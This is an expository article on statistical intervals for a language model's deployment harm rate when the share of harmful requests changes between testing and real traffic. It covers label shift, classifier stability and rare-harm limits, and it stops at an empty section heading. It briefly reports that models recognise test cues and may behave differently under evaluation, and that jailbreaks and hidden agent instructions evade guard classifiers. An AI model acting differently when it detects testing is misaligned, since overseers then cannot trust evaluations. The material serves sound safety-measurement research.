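# Valid uncertainty intervals for a model's harm rate when the share of harmful requests changes

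## Harm rates, request prevalence and what a confidence interval promises

A language model's harm rate is the probability that its response to a randomly drawn request is harmful. Developers estimate it before release by sending the model a set of test requests, grading the responses and reporting the harmful share. After release, what matters is the harm rate on the requests users send. The two rates can be far apart even if the model treats any given request the same way in both settings, because most test requests, unlike most user requests, ask for things the model should not provide.

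The statistical problem is to use results from the test set to estimate the harm rate on the requests users will send, and to state accurately how uncertain that estimate is. An interval computed on the test set alone does not solve this problem, because it can be narrow and correctly calculated yet far from the rate users will encounter.

### The harm rate as a weighted average

Test requests come from the evaluation distribution, P, and real requests come from the deployment distribution, Q. A request is harmful if it asks for something the model should not provide, and benign otherwise. The prevalence, π, is the share of requests that are harmful. The conditional harm rate h₁ is the probability of a harmful response given a harmful request, and h₀ is the corresponding probability given a benign request.

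Every harmful response follows either a harmful request or a benign one. Let Y = 1 mark a harmful request and Z = 1 a harmful response. The law of total probability then gives the overall harm rate H:

H = Pr(Y = 1) · Pr(Z = 1 | Y = 1) + Pr(Y = 0) · Pr(Z = 1 | Y = 0) = πh₁ + (1 − π)h₀

This holds under any distribution, as long as all three inputs belong to that distribution. If h₁ and h₀ happen to be the same under P and Q (a real assumption, and often a doubtful one), then only π moves, and the error from reading the test result as a deployment rate is

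H_P − H_Q = (π_P − π_Q)(h₁ − h₀).

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions, which leave out how common each kind of request is. They propose multiplying one minus the refusal rate by the prevalence of that kind of request in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refuses 97.8% of self-harm requests, which have a prevalence of 0.05%, and this gives roughly one unrefused request per 100,000. It refuses 95.1% of hateful requests, which have a prevalence of 0.14%, and this gives about seven per 100,000, several times the self-harm figure despite the similar refusal rates.

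That product is πh₁, with non-refusal used as a proxy for harm. It leaves out (1 − π)h₀, the contribution from benign requests, which sometimes lead to harmful responses. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people separately label 1,250 prompts and the responses of two production models on a four-point severity scale. Of the 141 responses with any harmful content, 32 followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe. Of those 32, 29 were at the lowest severity above "safe" and none were at the highest. But nearly all real requests are benign, so 1 − π is close to one and even a tiny h₀ can matter to the overall harm rate.

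### Test sets and real traffic

Safety test sets differ in their share of harmful requests, and none has a mix that resembles real traffic. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labeled malicious. Seven models answered these prompts, and 1,535 of the 41,944 prompt-response pairs (3.7%) were harmful. Figures from Hu and colleagues imply that about two thirds of their prompts were harmful; they wrote the set to cover severity levels and state that it does not estimate prevalence. At the extremes, the widely cited benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench are adversarial sets of 520 and 400 prompts, while the 250 safe prompts in XSTest check for excessive refusal.

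OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its main content-safety tests came from cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates on those tests do not represent average production traffic.

Nobody has published a clean estimate of how common harmful requests are in real use, and the proxies disagree. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of conversations from people who received free ChatGPT access in return for sharing their logs, ran two automatic toxicity classifiers over every user turn. One flagged 8.12% of turns and the other 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73% of turns, and at least one flagged 10.46%, so the apparent prevalence varies by almost a factor of three depending on which classifiers are used and how their flags are combined. It also depends on what counts as harmful. Sexual content made up 88.51% of the turns that the second classifier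 flagged, and excluding it would leave about 0.7% of all turns flagged. Toxic language is also a poor proxy for harmful requests, since people can ask politely for help with a poisoning or use toxic language in a harmless message.

Prevalence differs between products too. *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbots, found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. The rate ranged from 3–4% for Perplexity to 11–13% for Grok. These rates are per conversation and the WildChat figures are per turn, so they are not directly comparable.

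Narrower categories are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania. These messages are mostly not harmful requests in the sense used here, but they give a rough sense of scale. The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. Suicidal planning or intent appeared in the conversations of 0.15% of weekly users, three times the share of messages, even though the message figure also includes vaguer signs. OpenAI adds that at such low frequencies, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

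*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, directly compares harmful responses on tests and in traffic. On a set of challenging prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an unsafe rate of 16.9% for violence and 5.7% for hate. In production the rates were 13.7 and 39.0 per 100,000 turns, lower by factors of about 1,200 and 150. Violence had the higher rate on the test, but hate had the higher rate in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test rate was 0.0% and the production rate was 11.4 per 100,000. No single conversion factor could turn these test rates into the production rates. The difference in the share of harmful requests cannot fully explain the gaps, because OpenAI picked the challenging prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, which raises h₁ as well as π.

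### A worked example

The examples from here on use one invented evaluation. An evaluator tests a model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, and for now every response has a correct label. The evaluator also has a request classifier, a model that flags requests as harmful without looking at the response.

| | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
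| Harmful responses | 50 | 1 |
| Conditional harm rate | h₁ = 5% | h₀ = 0.1% |
| Flagged by the request classifier | 900 | 20 |
| Share flagged | 90% | 2% |

The raw harm rate is 51 out of 2,000, or 2.55%. The mixture formula gives the same number when π = 0.5.

In deployment the evaluator has 100,000 requests with no labels, and the classifier flags 3,760 of them. That 3.76% is not the prevalence. If 2% of the requests are harmful, the classifier should flag about 1,800 of the 2,000 harmful ones and 1,960 of the 98,000 benign ones, which adds up to exactly 3,760, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. Working backwards from the flags to the prevalence is a separate problem. Suppose for now that someone has supplied the answer, 2%. Then

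H_Q = 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00198,

or about 0.2%, a thirteenth of the raw rate. The two terms are almost equal (0.100% and 0.098%). A calculation that kept only πh₁ would have missed half of the harmful responses.

The evaluator tests on so many harmful requests because it is more efficient than random sampling. A random sample of 2,000 deployment requests would include about 40 harmful ones, and the evaluator would expect about four harmful responses in total. Only two of those would come from harmful requests, which is too few to learn much about h₁. Oversampling harmful requests fixes this, but the resulting raw rate doesn't describe any real population of requests.

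### What coverage means

Another 2,000 test requests from the same source would give a different count from 51. A confidence interval is a rule that turns a sample into a range, and its coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the range contains the true value. The range varies between samples while the true value stays fixed, so "95%" describes the rule, not the probability that one particular range contains the true value. Calculating that probability would also require a prior belief about the rate.

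The true value here is the harm rate under the distribution that supplied the sample. A correct 95% interval from the evaluation therefore covers H_P 95% of the time, but it has no guaranteed coverage of H_Q.

With a finite-sample guarantee, coverage is at least 95% at every sample size and for every true rate, given the stated assumptions. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker, because coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows but may fall short at any particular size. Many practical methods have only an asymptotic guarantee. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds its interval from a large-sample variance formula, then improves it for small samples by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts. Whether a sample counts as large here depends more on the number of harmful responses than on the number of requests,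 so a thousand benign requests with one harmful response is a small sample.

A confidence interval for a rate also differs from a prediction set for one outcome. A prediction set is a list of possible labels for the next response that contains the actual label with, say, 95% probability. In the example, a rule that predicts "safe" for every request has 97.45% coverage on the evaluation distribution and 99.8% in deployment. It meets the 95% target in both places, but its predictions can't be used to tell which of the two harm rates is 0.2%. In its basic form, conformal prediction, which a later section covers, guarantees coverage for prediction sets rather than for rates.

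### Intervals for a count of harmful responses

If n requests are drawn independently and each has the same unknown probability p of getting a harmful response, the number of harmful responses, k, follows a binomial distribution.

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that the data do not rule out. Its lower limit is the p at which k or more harmful responses would have probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so its coverage guarantee holds at any sample size. Because counts are whole numbers, actual coverage usually exceeds 95%, and the interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be.

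The Wilson interval swaps the exact probabilities for a normal approximation, but evaluates the standard error at each candidate p instead of at the observed proportion p̂ = k/n. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval guarantees 95% coverage only asymptotically. In finite samples, coverage tends to stay near 95% but can dip below it when p is close to zero or one. The interval still has some width when the observed rate p̂ is exactly zero or one, whereas the textbook interval p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) collapses to a single point. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice for victims of technology-facilitated abuse, reports Wilson intervals for 50 responses from each of five chatbots. One system's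 responses were persuasive in all 50 cases, and the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%. With 50 responses, rates nearer the middle of the scale remain very uncertain. For example, 24% of Claude's responses gave damaging guidance, with an interval from 14.3% to 37.4%.

For 51 harmful responses in 2,000, both methods give an interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.3%. The deployment rate of 0.2% is far below this interval. The arithmetic is correct, and more test requests of the same mix would only narrow the interval around 2.55%. If h₁ and h₀ stay the same, about 37% of deployment requests would have to be harmful for the deployment harm rate to reach even the lower end of the interval.

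The choice of method matters more for rare events. With one harmful response in 1,000 benign requests, the textbook interval runs from about −0.1% to 0.3%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

When n trials produce no harmful responses, the upper 95% limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the harm rate is p, the probability of seeing no harmful responses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n, because it allows only 2.5% error on that side.

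### An interval when the deployment prevalence is known

If the evaluator knows π_Q, and the conditional harm rates carry over from test to deployment, a valid interval for H_Q takes three steps.

1. Compute a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each class separately. In the example this gives 3.57% to 6.77% for h₁, and 0.0013% to 0.64% for h₀.
2. Each interval misses with probability at most 2.5%, so the chance that at least one of them misses is at most 5%, and both are right at least 95% of the time.
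3. Put the two lower limits into the mixture formula, then the two upper limits. H_Q rises with both h₁ and h₀, so whenever both class intervals are right the result must contain it.

With π_Q = 2%, the lower limit is 0.02 × 3.57% + 0.98 × 0.0013% ≈ 0.07%, and the upper limit is 0.02 × 6.77% + 0.98 × 0.64% ≈ 0.76%. This interval contains the deployment rate and does not overlap the raw interval.

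The interval is also wide, with an upper limit about ten times the lower one, and almost all of the width comes from the benign class. That class contributes 0.62 points of the 0.76% upper limit, because a single harmful response in 1,000 gives only a loose estimate of h₀. An evaluator with more money ought therefore to spend it on testing benign requests. Ten times as many harmful requests, with the same 5% rate, would lower the upper limit only to about 0.73%. Ten times as many benign requests, with 10 harmful responses among 10,000, would shrink the interval to roughly 0.11% to 0.33%.

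Adding the two large-sample variances and taking 1.96 standard errors on each side gives an interval of 0.004% to 0.39%, about half as wide as the three-step interval. But if h₀ is 0.1%, this nominal 95% interval covers the true rate only about 63% of the time in this example. A sample of 1,000 benign requests then has a 37% chance of containing no harmful responses. When that happens, the estimated variance for the benign class is zero, and the interval shrinks to a narrow band around πh₁ that almost always misses the true rate. The three-step interval is somewhat wider than necessary because it allows for both class rates being at their worst at once. Sharper finite-sample methods exist, but with only one harmful response in the larger class, no method can give a narrow interval that reliably achieves 95% coverage.

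### How little a clean result shows about very rare harms

A benchmark run with no harmful responses can only establish an upper limit of 3/n on the harm rate, and for severe harms that limit may be far too high. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates that the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, for a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. For the largest suite in the audit, which has 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%.

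The same arithmetic shows how often an unsafe model would pass. These are Kaur's probabilities that a model with a given true harm rate produces a completely clean run:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
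| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that does harm once in 10,000 requests would cause no harm in a test of 520 prompts 95% of the time. The evaluator would need 29,956 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

Kaur then asks how far a clean run should shift anyone's opinion. Suppose the harm rate is either p or p/2. A clean run is more likely if the rate is p/2, and the probability of a clean run at p divided by its probability at p/2 is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With p at one in 1,000 and 520 prompts, this ratio is 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would then give the higher rate a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with. Halving the odds takes a clean run of roughly 1.39/p prompts. An evaluator who can run at most 100,000 prompts therefore cannot halve the odds for any harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even if every run is clean.

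Kaur stresses that the result reverses for common harms. At a rate of one in 100, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds of the more dangerous hypothesis. A clean run of 520 then provides 3.8 bits of evidence for the safer hypothesis, whereas a single harmful response in a domain of rare harms provides at most one bit for the more dangerous one.

The figure of 100,000 is a practical limit that could be raised. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million production conversations, and a ceiling of that size would lower the boundary to around one in a million. Each tenfold drop in the harm rate would still require ten times as many prompts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a million conversations simulated with their own method.

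When harmful requests are rare, a benchmark made up of them can tightly limit their contribution to the deployment harm rate. Suppose all 520 prompts are harmful requests, representative of those in traffic, and the model passes every one. Then h₁ is at most 0.57%, and at a prevalence of 2% the contribution πh₁ is at most 0.0115%, about one in 8,700. Establishing the same limit from a random sample of traffic would take about 26,000 requests with no harmful responses. The benchmark doesn't measure h₀, which needs its own test.

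All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many variants of the same few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the rest. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,100 prompts carry about as much information as 620 independent ones. Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. For the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, this supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail at least once in five samples. The harm rate a user would meet is the share of responses that fail, which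 can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

The most serious limit does not depend on sample size. Kaur describes a model whose harmful responses all fall in one region of possible requests, which is almost never sampled in testing but comes up constantly in real traffic. Such a model passes any feasible benchmark, yet its deployment harm rate can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Knowing the prevalence does not rule this out, because the untested region could lie entirely within either the harmful or the benign class. The three-step interval above excludes it only by assuming that h₁ and h₀ are the same in the test and in deployment.

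## What must stay the same when the mix of requests changes

Whether h₁ and h₀ carry over to deployment depends on how the test requests differ from the real ones. Let X be the text of a request, and let p and q be probabilities under P and Q. The evaluator sees X and Y for every test request but only X in deployment, and many combinations of prevalence and wording could produce the same unlabelled traffic. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the problem cannot be solved without assuming something about what P and Q have in common.

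### Four kinds of shift

Each kind of shift leaves a different part of the distribution unchanged and requires a different importance weight, the number that multiplies a test result so that the weighted test set matches deployment.

| Shift | What stays the same | Deployment distribution q(x, y) | Importance weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | Requests within each class | q(y) p(x∣y) | q(y) / p(y) |
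| Covariate shift | Probability of each label, given the text | q(x) p(y∣x) | q(x) / p(x) |
| Subpopulation shift | Requests within each group k, whose share moves from κₖ to λₖ | Σₖ λₖ pₖ(x, y) | λₖ / κₖ |
| Change in class-conditional wording | Nothing in general | q(y) q(x∣y), with q(x∣y) ≠ p(x∣y) | q(y) q(x∣y) / [p(y) p(x∣y)] |

Under label shift, harmful requests become rarer or more common, but the distribution of requests within the harmful class stays the same. In the running example, the harmful class has weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and the benign class has weight 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The 50 harmful responses to harmful requests then count as 2, and the one harmful response to a benign request counts as 1.96. The total is 3.96 out of 2,000, or 0.198%, which matches the mixture formula.

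Under covariate shift, users might ask more about chemistry and less about cooking, but any given text is as likely to be harmful as before. The weight then depends on the whole text. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, note that the evaluator observes X in both cases, but label shift requires a ratio of probabilities of Y, which nobody observes in deployment.

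The label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can both hold if the text alone determines the label. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on chatbots, assumes this. It allows prompts and class shares to drift, but the label of a given prompt never changes. Label shift is then the special case of covariate shift in which q(x)/p(x) has one value for all harmful texts and another for all benign ones.

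The label shift and covariate shift assumptions conflict when the label depends on a purpose that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose a question about dangerous drug combinations makes up 10% of harmful requests and 0.5% of benign ones. If half of all requests are harmful, 95% of the people who ask it have a harmful purpose. If only 2% of requests are harmful, that share falls to 29% under label shift but stays at 95% under covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) observes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ noticeably. It also analyses a more general model that includes both, and finds that unlabelled deployment data are not enough to determine that model without further assumptions.

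Under subpopulation shift, the shares of different groups of requests change, and these groups may be narrower than "harmful" and "benign". For example, harmful requests might consist of fraud, self-harm and weapons requests, and the share of fraud requests might grow before an election. Label shift is the case where "harmful" and "benign" are the only groups.

The hardest case is when the wording of requests changes within a class. People may ask for the same things in new slang or another language, and the weight then requires q(x | y), which the evaluator can't estimate directly without deployment labels. Texts that never occur under P have no finite weight. Deliberate rewording to get past a classifier or a model is the extreme version, which a later section covers.

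One compromise is to let the wording change a little. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) gives the usual definition of this "relaxed" label shift, which requires the distance between p(x | y) and q(x | y) to be at most some ε for each class. If the distance is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of texts, then each conditional harm rate can move by at most ε. This bound is loose when harm is rare. With ε = 1%, h₀ could rise from 0.1% to 1.1% and h₁ from 5% to 6%, which would raise the deployment harm rate from 0.2% to 1.2%.

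### The argument for label shift

The usual argument for assuming label shift comes from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak produces more cases of pneumonia, but pneumonia still looks much the same on an X-ray. A corresponding argument can be made for requests.

1. Intent precedes text. People want something, and then they write a request for it.
2. The way people with a given intent write does not depend on how many of them there are.
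3. The model responds only to the text.
4. So the conditional harm rates carry over from the test to deployment.

To see why the conclusion follows, let r(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful response to text x. Then

h_y = Σₓ p(x | y) r(x).

The premises about intent and numbers keep p(x | y) fixed, the premise about the model keeps r(x) fixed, and the sum depends on nothing else. The deployment harm rate is the average of r(X) over Q. *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) studies how to estimate averages of this general form when only the class shares change.

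All three premises roughly hold for some comparisons, such as one month of traffic with the next on the same product. They are much less reliable when comparing a test set with deployment.

### Intent, labels and changes of policy

Nobody observes intent in a safety evaluation. An annotator labels each request by reading its text and applying a policy, so in practice the label comes from the text and not the other way round.

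Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, separate domains where the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, from domains where the features determine the class. Their example of the latter is a golfer who plays only if the weather is pleasant and the day is free. If the golfer starts playing more often, the weather or the golfer's schedule must have changed, and the mix of days within each class has probably changed too. They accept that in such a domain, a classifier's error rates are unlikely to stay the same when the base rate changes.

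Policy changes show the problem most clearly, because they can change h₁ even when users write the same requests and the model stays the same. Suppose 2% of traffic is harmful and h₁ is 5%. A new policy forbids help with a borderline kind of request that makes up another 2% of traffic, which the model has been answering 60% of the time. Prevalence doubles to 4%, and h₁ jumps to (0.02 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%)/0.04 = 32.5%. Relabeling the test requests and responses under the new policy fixes this and takes fairly little work, but it only works if the test set contains enough of the borderline requests.

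An evaluator can also produce label shift by design, whether x causes y or y causes x. If the evaluator draws test requests at random from the harmful and the benign parts of real traffic, in any proportion, the distribution within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Few safety tests sample this way. According to Williams and colleagues, pre-deployment evaluations mostly use prompts chosen to be difficult, severe or adversarial, so p(x | y) in the test already differs from p(x | y) in real traffic.

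### News events and new users

The share of harmful requests seldom changes without the content of requests changing too. After a widely reported poisoning, more people will ask about that poison, some with bad intentions and most out of curiosity. The share of harmful requests may rise, but that poison will also account for more of both the harmful and the benign requests. If the model handles that topic unusually well or badly, its harm rates on harmful and benign requests, h₁ and h₀, will both change.

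Fawcett and Flach concede this even for domains where the class does produce the features, using mobile phone fraud as their example. Legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. Fraudsters have subgroups too, and all these subgroups behave differently. If fraud increases because one subgroup of fraudsters grows, the typical fraudulent account changes, and the detector's error rates may change too. Similarly, diagnostic tests tend to be more sensitive and less specific where a disease is more common, probably in part because the range of severity also differs in those places.

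A new group of users can also change h₀, for example when a product launches in another country. In the running example, benign requests account for about half of the harm rate, so doubling h₀ would raise that rate by about half. This change would probably be harder to notice than a change among harmful requests.

Piet and colleagues measured this kind of drift over time. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and 19,650 benign queries, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They assume that labels never change, so the rise comes from changes in wording within the harmful class. They also assume that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector, so misses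 can increase even without attacks aimed at it. The timeline is partly reconstructed, because many of the jailbreaks were sampled from an archived website and weighted by how many votes each had on a given day.

### What the model responds to

A chatbot's response depends on the system prompt, the conversation so far, and perhaps files or search results, as well as the latest message. If we define X as everything the model receives, the premise is true almost by definition for a fixed model with fixed settings. But the rest of the argument is then harder to defend, because X includes the model's own earlier replies, which the user's intent does not determine. Replacing the model changes those replies, and so changes p(x | y). To isolate this effect, Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.4 behaved when continuing conversations begun by GPT-5.2 with how it behaved when continuing its own.

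Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues found that models reasoned about being tested at a different rate in traditional evaluations than in production, but at close to the production rate in simulated conversations. The model picks up the cues from its input, so this doesn't strictly contradict the premise. But test inputs contain cues that real ones lack, and r(x) may be lower for inputs with those cues.

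### Two conditions that are enough

Label shift requires every possible text to keep its probability within its class. A harm-rate estimate needs much less than that:

- **Stable classifier errors:** the request classifier flags the same share of harmful requests, and the same share of benign requests, in deployment as in the test.
- **Stable conditional harm rates:** h₁ and h₀ are the same in deployment as in the test.

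Stable classifier error rates let the evaluator turn the share of flagged requests into a prevalence, and stable conditional harm rates let them turn that prevalence into a harm rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift implies stable error rates for any fixed classifier. It also implies stable conditional harm rates if the model's behaviour on each text is fixed. Both conditions can hold without label shift. For example, if all users started writing in lower case, that would violate label shift, but both conditions would still hold if capitalisation doesn't affect the classifier or the model.

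Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call the classifier condition "weak prior shift" and prove that it is enough for estimating prevalence if the classifier's average output differs between the classes. That condition does not constrain the responses. The classifier's sensitivity and h₁ are averages of different functions over the same harmful texts, so a change in the texts can change either average without changing the other.

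Suppose first that only the classifier's errors change. New but harmless slang raises its false-positive rate from 2% to 3%, which produces 980 extra flags among 98,000 benign requests. An evaluator who still assumes 2% will attribute these flags to harmful requests and estimate their prevalence at 3.1% when it is 2%. The estimated harm rate will then be 0.25% when the true rate is 0.2%.

Real classifiers can be much less stable than this. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in the data try to hijack an AI agent. The false-positive rates were nearly equal, at 9% and 10%. If the mix of these two kinds of violation in traffic shifted from 90/10 to 50/50, sensitivity would fall from 82% to about 70%. *Evaluating the Robustness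 of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 newly written ones. One model, Nemotron-Safety-8B, scored 64.8% on the public prompts and 24.1% on the new ones. The new prompts relied more on context and less on openly harmful wording, but the public ones may also have been in the training data, in which case the error rates measured on them never applied to new requests.

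Routine maintenance can break the classifier condition too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) concerns probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. After a model update, operators may rescale a probe's scores using the average score of a recent pool of requests. If that pool has a larger share of harmful requests than the original pool, its average is higher and every rescaled score is lower. The probe then flags a smaller share of both harmful and benign requests, so a change in prevalence alters its error rates even when the wording of requests stays the same.

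Unlabelled traffic allows a partial check of whether the classifier's behaviour within each class has stayed the same. If it has, and the classifier outputs a continuous score, the distribution of scores in deployment must be a mixture of the two class distributions seen in testing. Vaz and colleagues find the best-fitting mixture, measure its distance from the deployment distribution, and simulate how large that distance would be by chance. In their simulations, the check kept to its 5% false-alarm rate and usually detected violations. It has almost no power when the classifier gives only yes-or-no flags, because in the running example any flagged share between 2% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence.

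The test can also pass when the score distributions of benign or harmful requests have changed. Suppose a tenth of benign requests come to have the same score distribution as harmful requests. The deployment scores would still fit a mixture of the original benign and harmful distributions perfectly, but the apparent prevalence would be 11.8% when the true prevalence is 2%. No test on requests alone can check the conditional harm rates, because they depend on the model's answers.

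### A hidden mix inside the harmful class

The conditional harm rates can also fail alone. Suppose the harmful class contains two subclasses, and the model gives a harmful response to 1% of requests in subclass A and 20% in subclass B. If the test set has nine A requests for every B request, the class rate is

h₁ = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

If harmful requests in deployment are split evenly, it is

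h₁ = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The model treats each subclass exactly as it did before. If the classifier flags 90% of each subclass, its sensitivity is unchanged, the prevalence estimate is right, and the test on scores may not detect the change. At a prevalence of 2%, with h₀ still at 0.1%, the deployment harm rate is 0.31%, but the evaluator calculates 0.16%. With 1,000 harmful test requests, the interval around their 2.9% harm rate runs from roughly 2% to 4%, which excludes the 10.5% rate for harmful requests in deployment.

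### Finer classes and what they cost

The remedy is to treat A and B as separate classes, each with its own share and harm rate. If πₖ is the deployment share of class k among all requests, then H_Q = Σₖ πₖhₖ. This assumes only that behaviour is stable within A and within B, which is weaker than assuming stability within their union. Splitting helps in proportion to the difference between the harm rates, so it gains nothing when they are equal. Here, every 10 percentage points that move from A to B add 1.9 points to h₁.

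Finer classes need more test data. Suppose all 1,000 harmful test requests received safe responses. If the evaluator treats them as one class and also tests the benign class, the three-step method gives an upper limit of 0.44% for h₁. If the evaluator instead splits them into ten subclasses of 100, eleven intervals must share the 5% chance of error, and the upper limit for each subclass is about 6%. Unlike the 0.44% limit, which holds only for the tested mix, the 6% limit holds for any mix of the ten subclasses.

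The evaluator can estimate the class shares from the request classifier's outputs only if the classifier can also tell the classes apart. Lipton and colleagues give an error bound with a factor of 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each predicted label. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes, σ is zero and the method fails. Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the test-set share of the rarest class, so going from two equal classes to twenty reduces σ from 0.5 to 0.05 and increases the factor a hundredfold.

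Every class that occurs in deployment must also appear in the test set. Each subclass can itself contain a mix of requests with different harm rates, so splitting classes into subclasses has no natural end. It is sensible to stop when the remaining differences in harm rate are too small to matter, or when there is too little data to detect them.

### When the mix of groups is unknown

Sometimes the evaluator can observe a relevant trait z, such as the language of a request or the product it came through. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) lets the share of each class change separately for each value of z, and assumes only that q(x | y, z) = p(x | y, z). Its example is a disease that affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the original data, and 10% and 50% in the new data. If the age groups are of equal size, the overall prevalence is 30% both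 times, so a method that corrects only for label shift would make no adjustment. Similarly, harmful requests could move from a consumer app to a developer interface where the model refuses less, while their overall share stays the same.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk estimate the new class shares from unlabelled data. They use the current estimate of the shares to calculate how probable each label is for each case, update the estimate from those probabilities, and repeat. On medical records, this gave better balanced accuracy than existing methods.

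Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, give three methods for building prediction sets. The first two use calibration data with group labels and train a domain classifier to predict which group each new case comes from. The first method weights the calibration data separately for each new case, using its predicted group probabilities. The second averages those probabilities over all the deployment cases and uses a single set of weights. The third method, for data without group labels, weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new case and discards the least similar ones.

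They tested these on images from 26 groups, in 100 simulated deployments with different mixes and a coverage target of 95%. Both methods that use a domain classifier reached the target in every deployment, and the similarity method did in most. Standard conformal prediction fell short in some. The paper gives no separate guarantee for the similarity method. It guarantees coverage for the averaging method only if the classifier's average predictions match the true group shares in every deployment mix considered. This condition is hard to meet for harmful requests, because a classifier that correctly gives the drug question above a 95% chance of being harmful at one prevalence is badly wrong at another. Groups of images are probably easier to tell apart than harmful and harmless requests.

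Wang and colleagues also tried calibrating for the hardest group alone, which always reached the target but made the prediction sets much more cautious than necessary. The equivalent for a harm rate is to assume that every harmful request belongs to the worst subclass. In the hidden-mix example, this makes h₁ at most 20%. At a prevalence of 2%, the deployment harm rate is then at most 0.5%, about three times the evaluator's mistaken estimate of 0.16%. In practice, the evaluator would have to use the upper confidence limit for subclass B, which is higher than 20%. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the mix within the harmful class for this bound, but must assume that deployment contains no kind of harmful request with a higher harm rate than those in the test.

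## Estimating the share of harmful requests from unlabelled traffic

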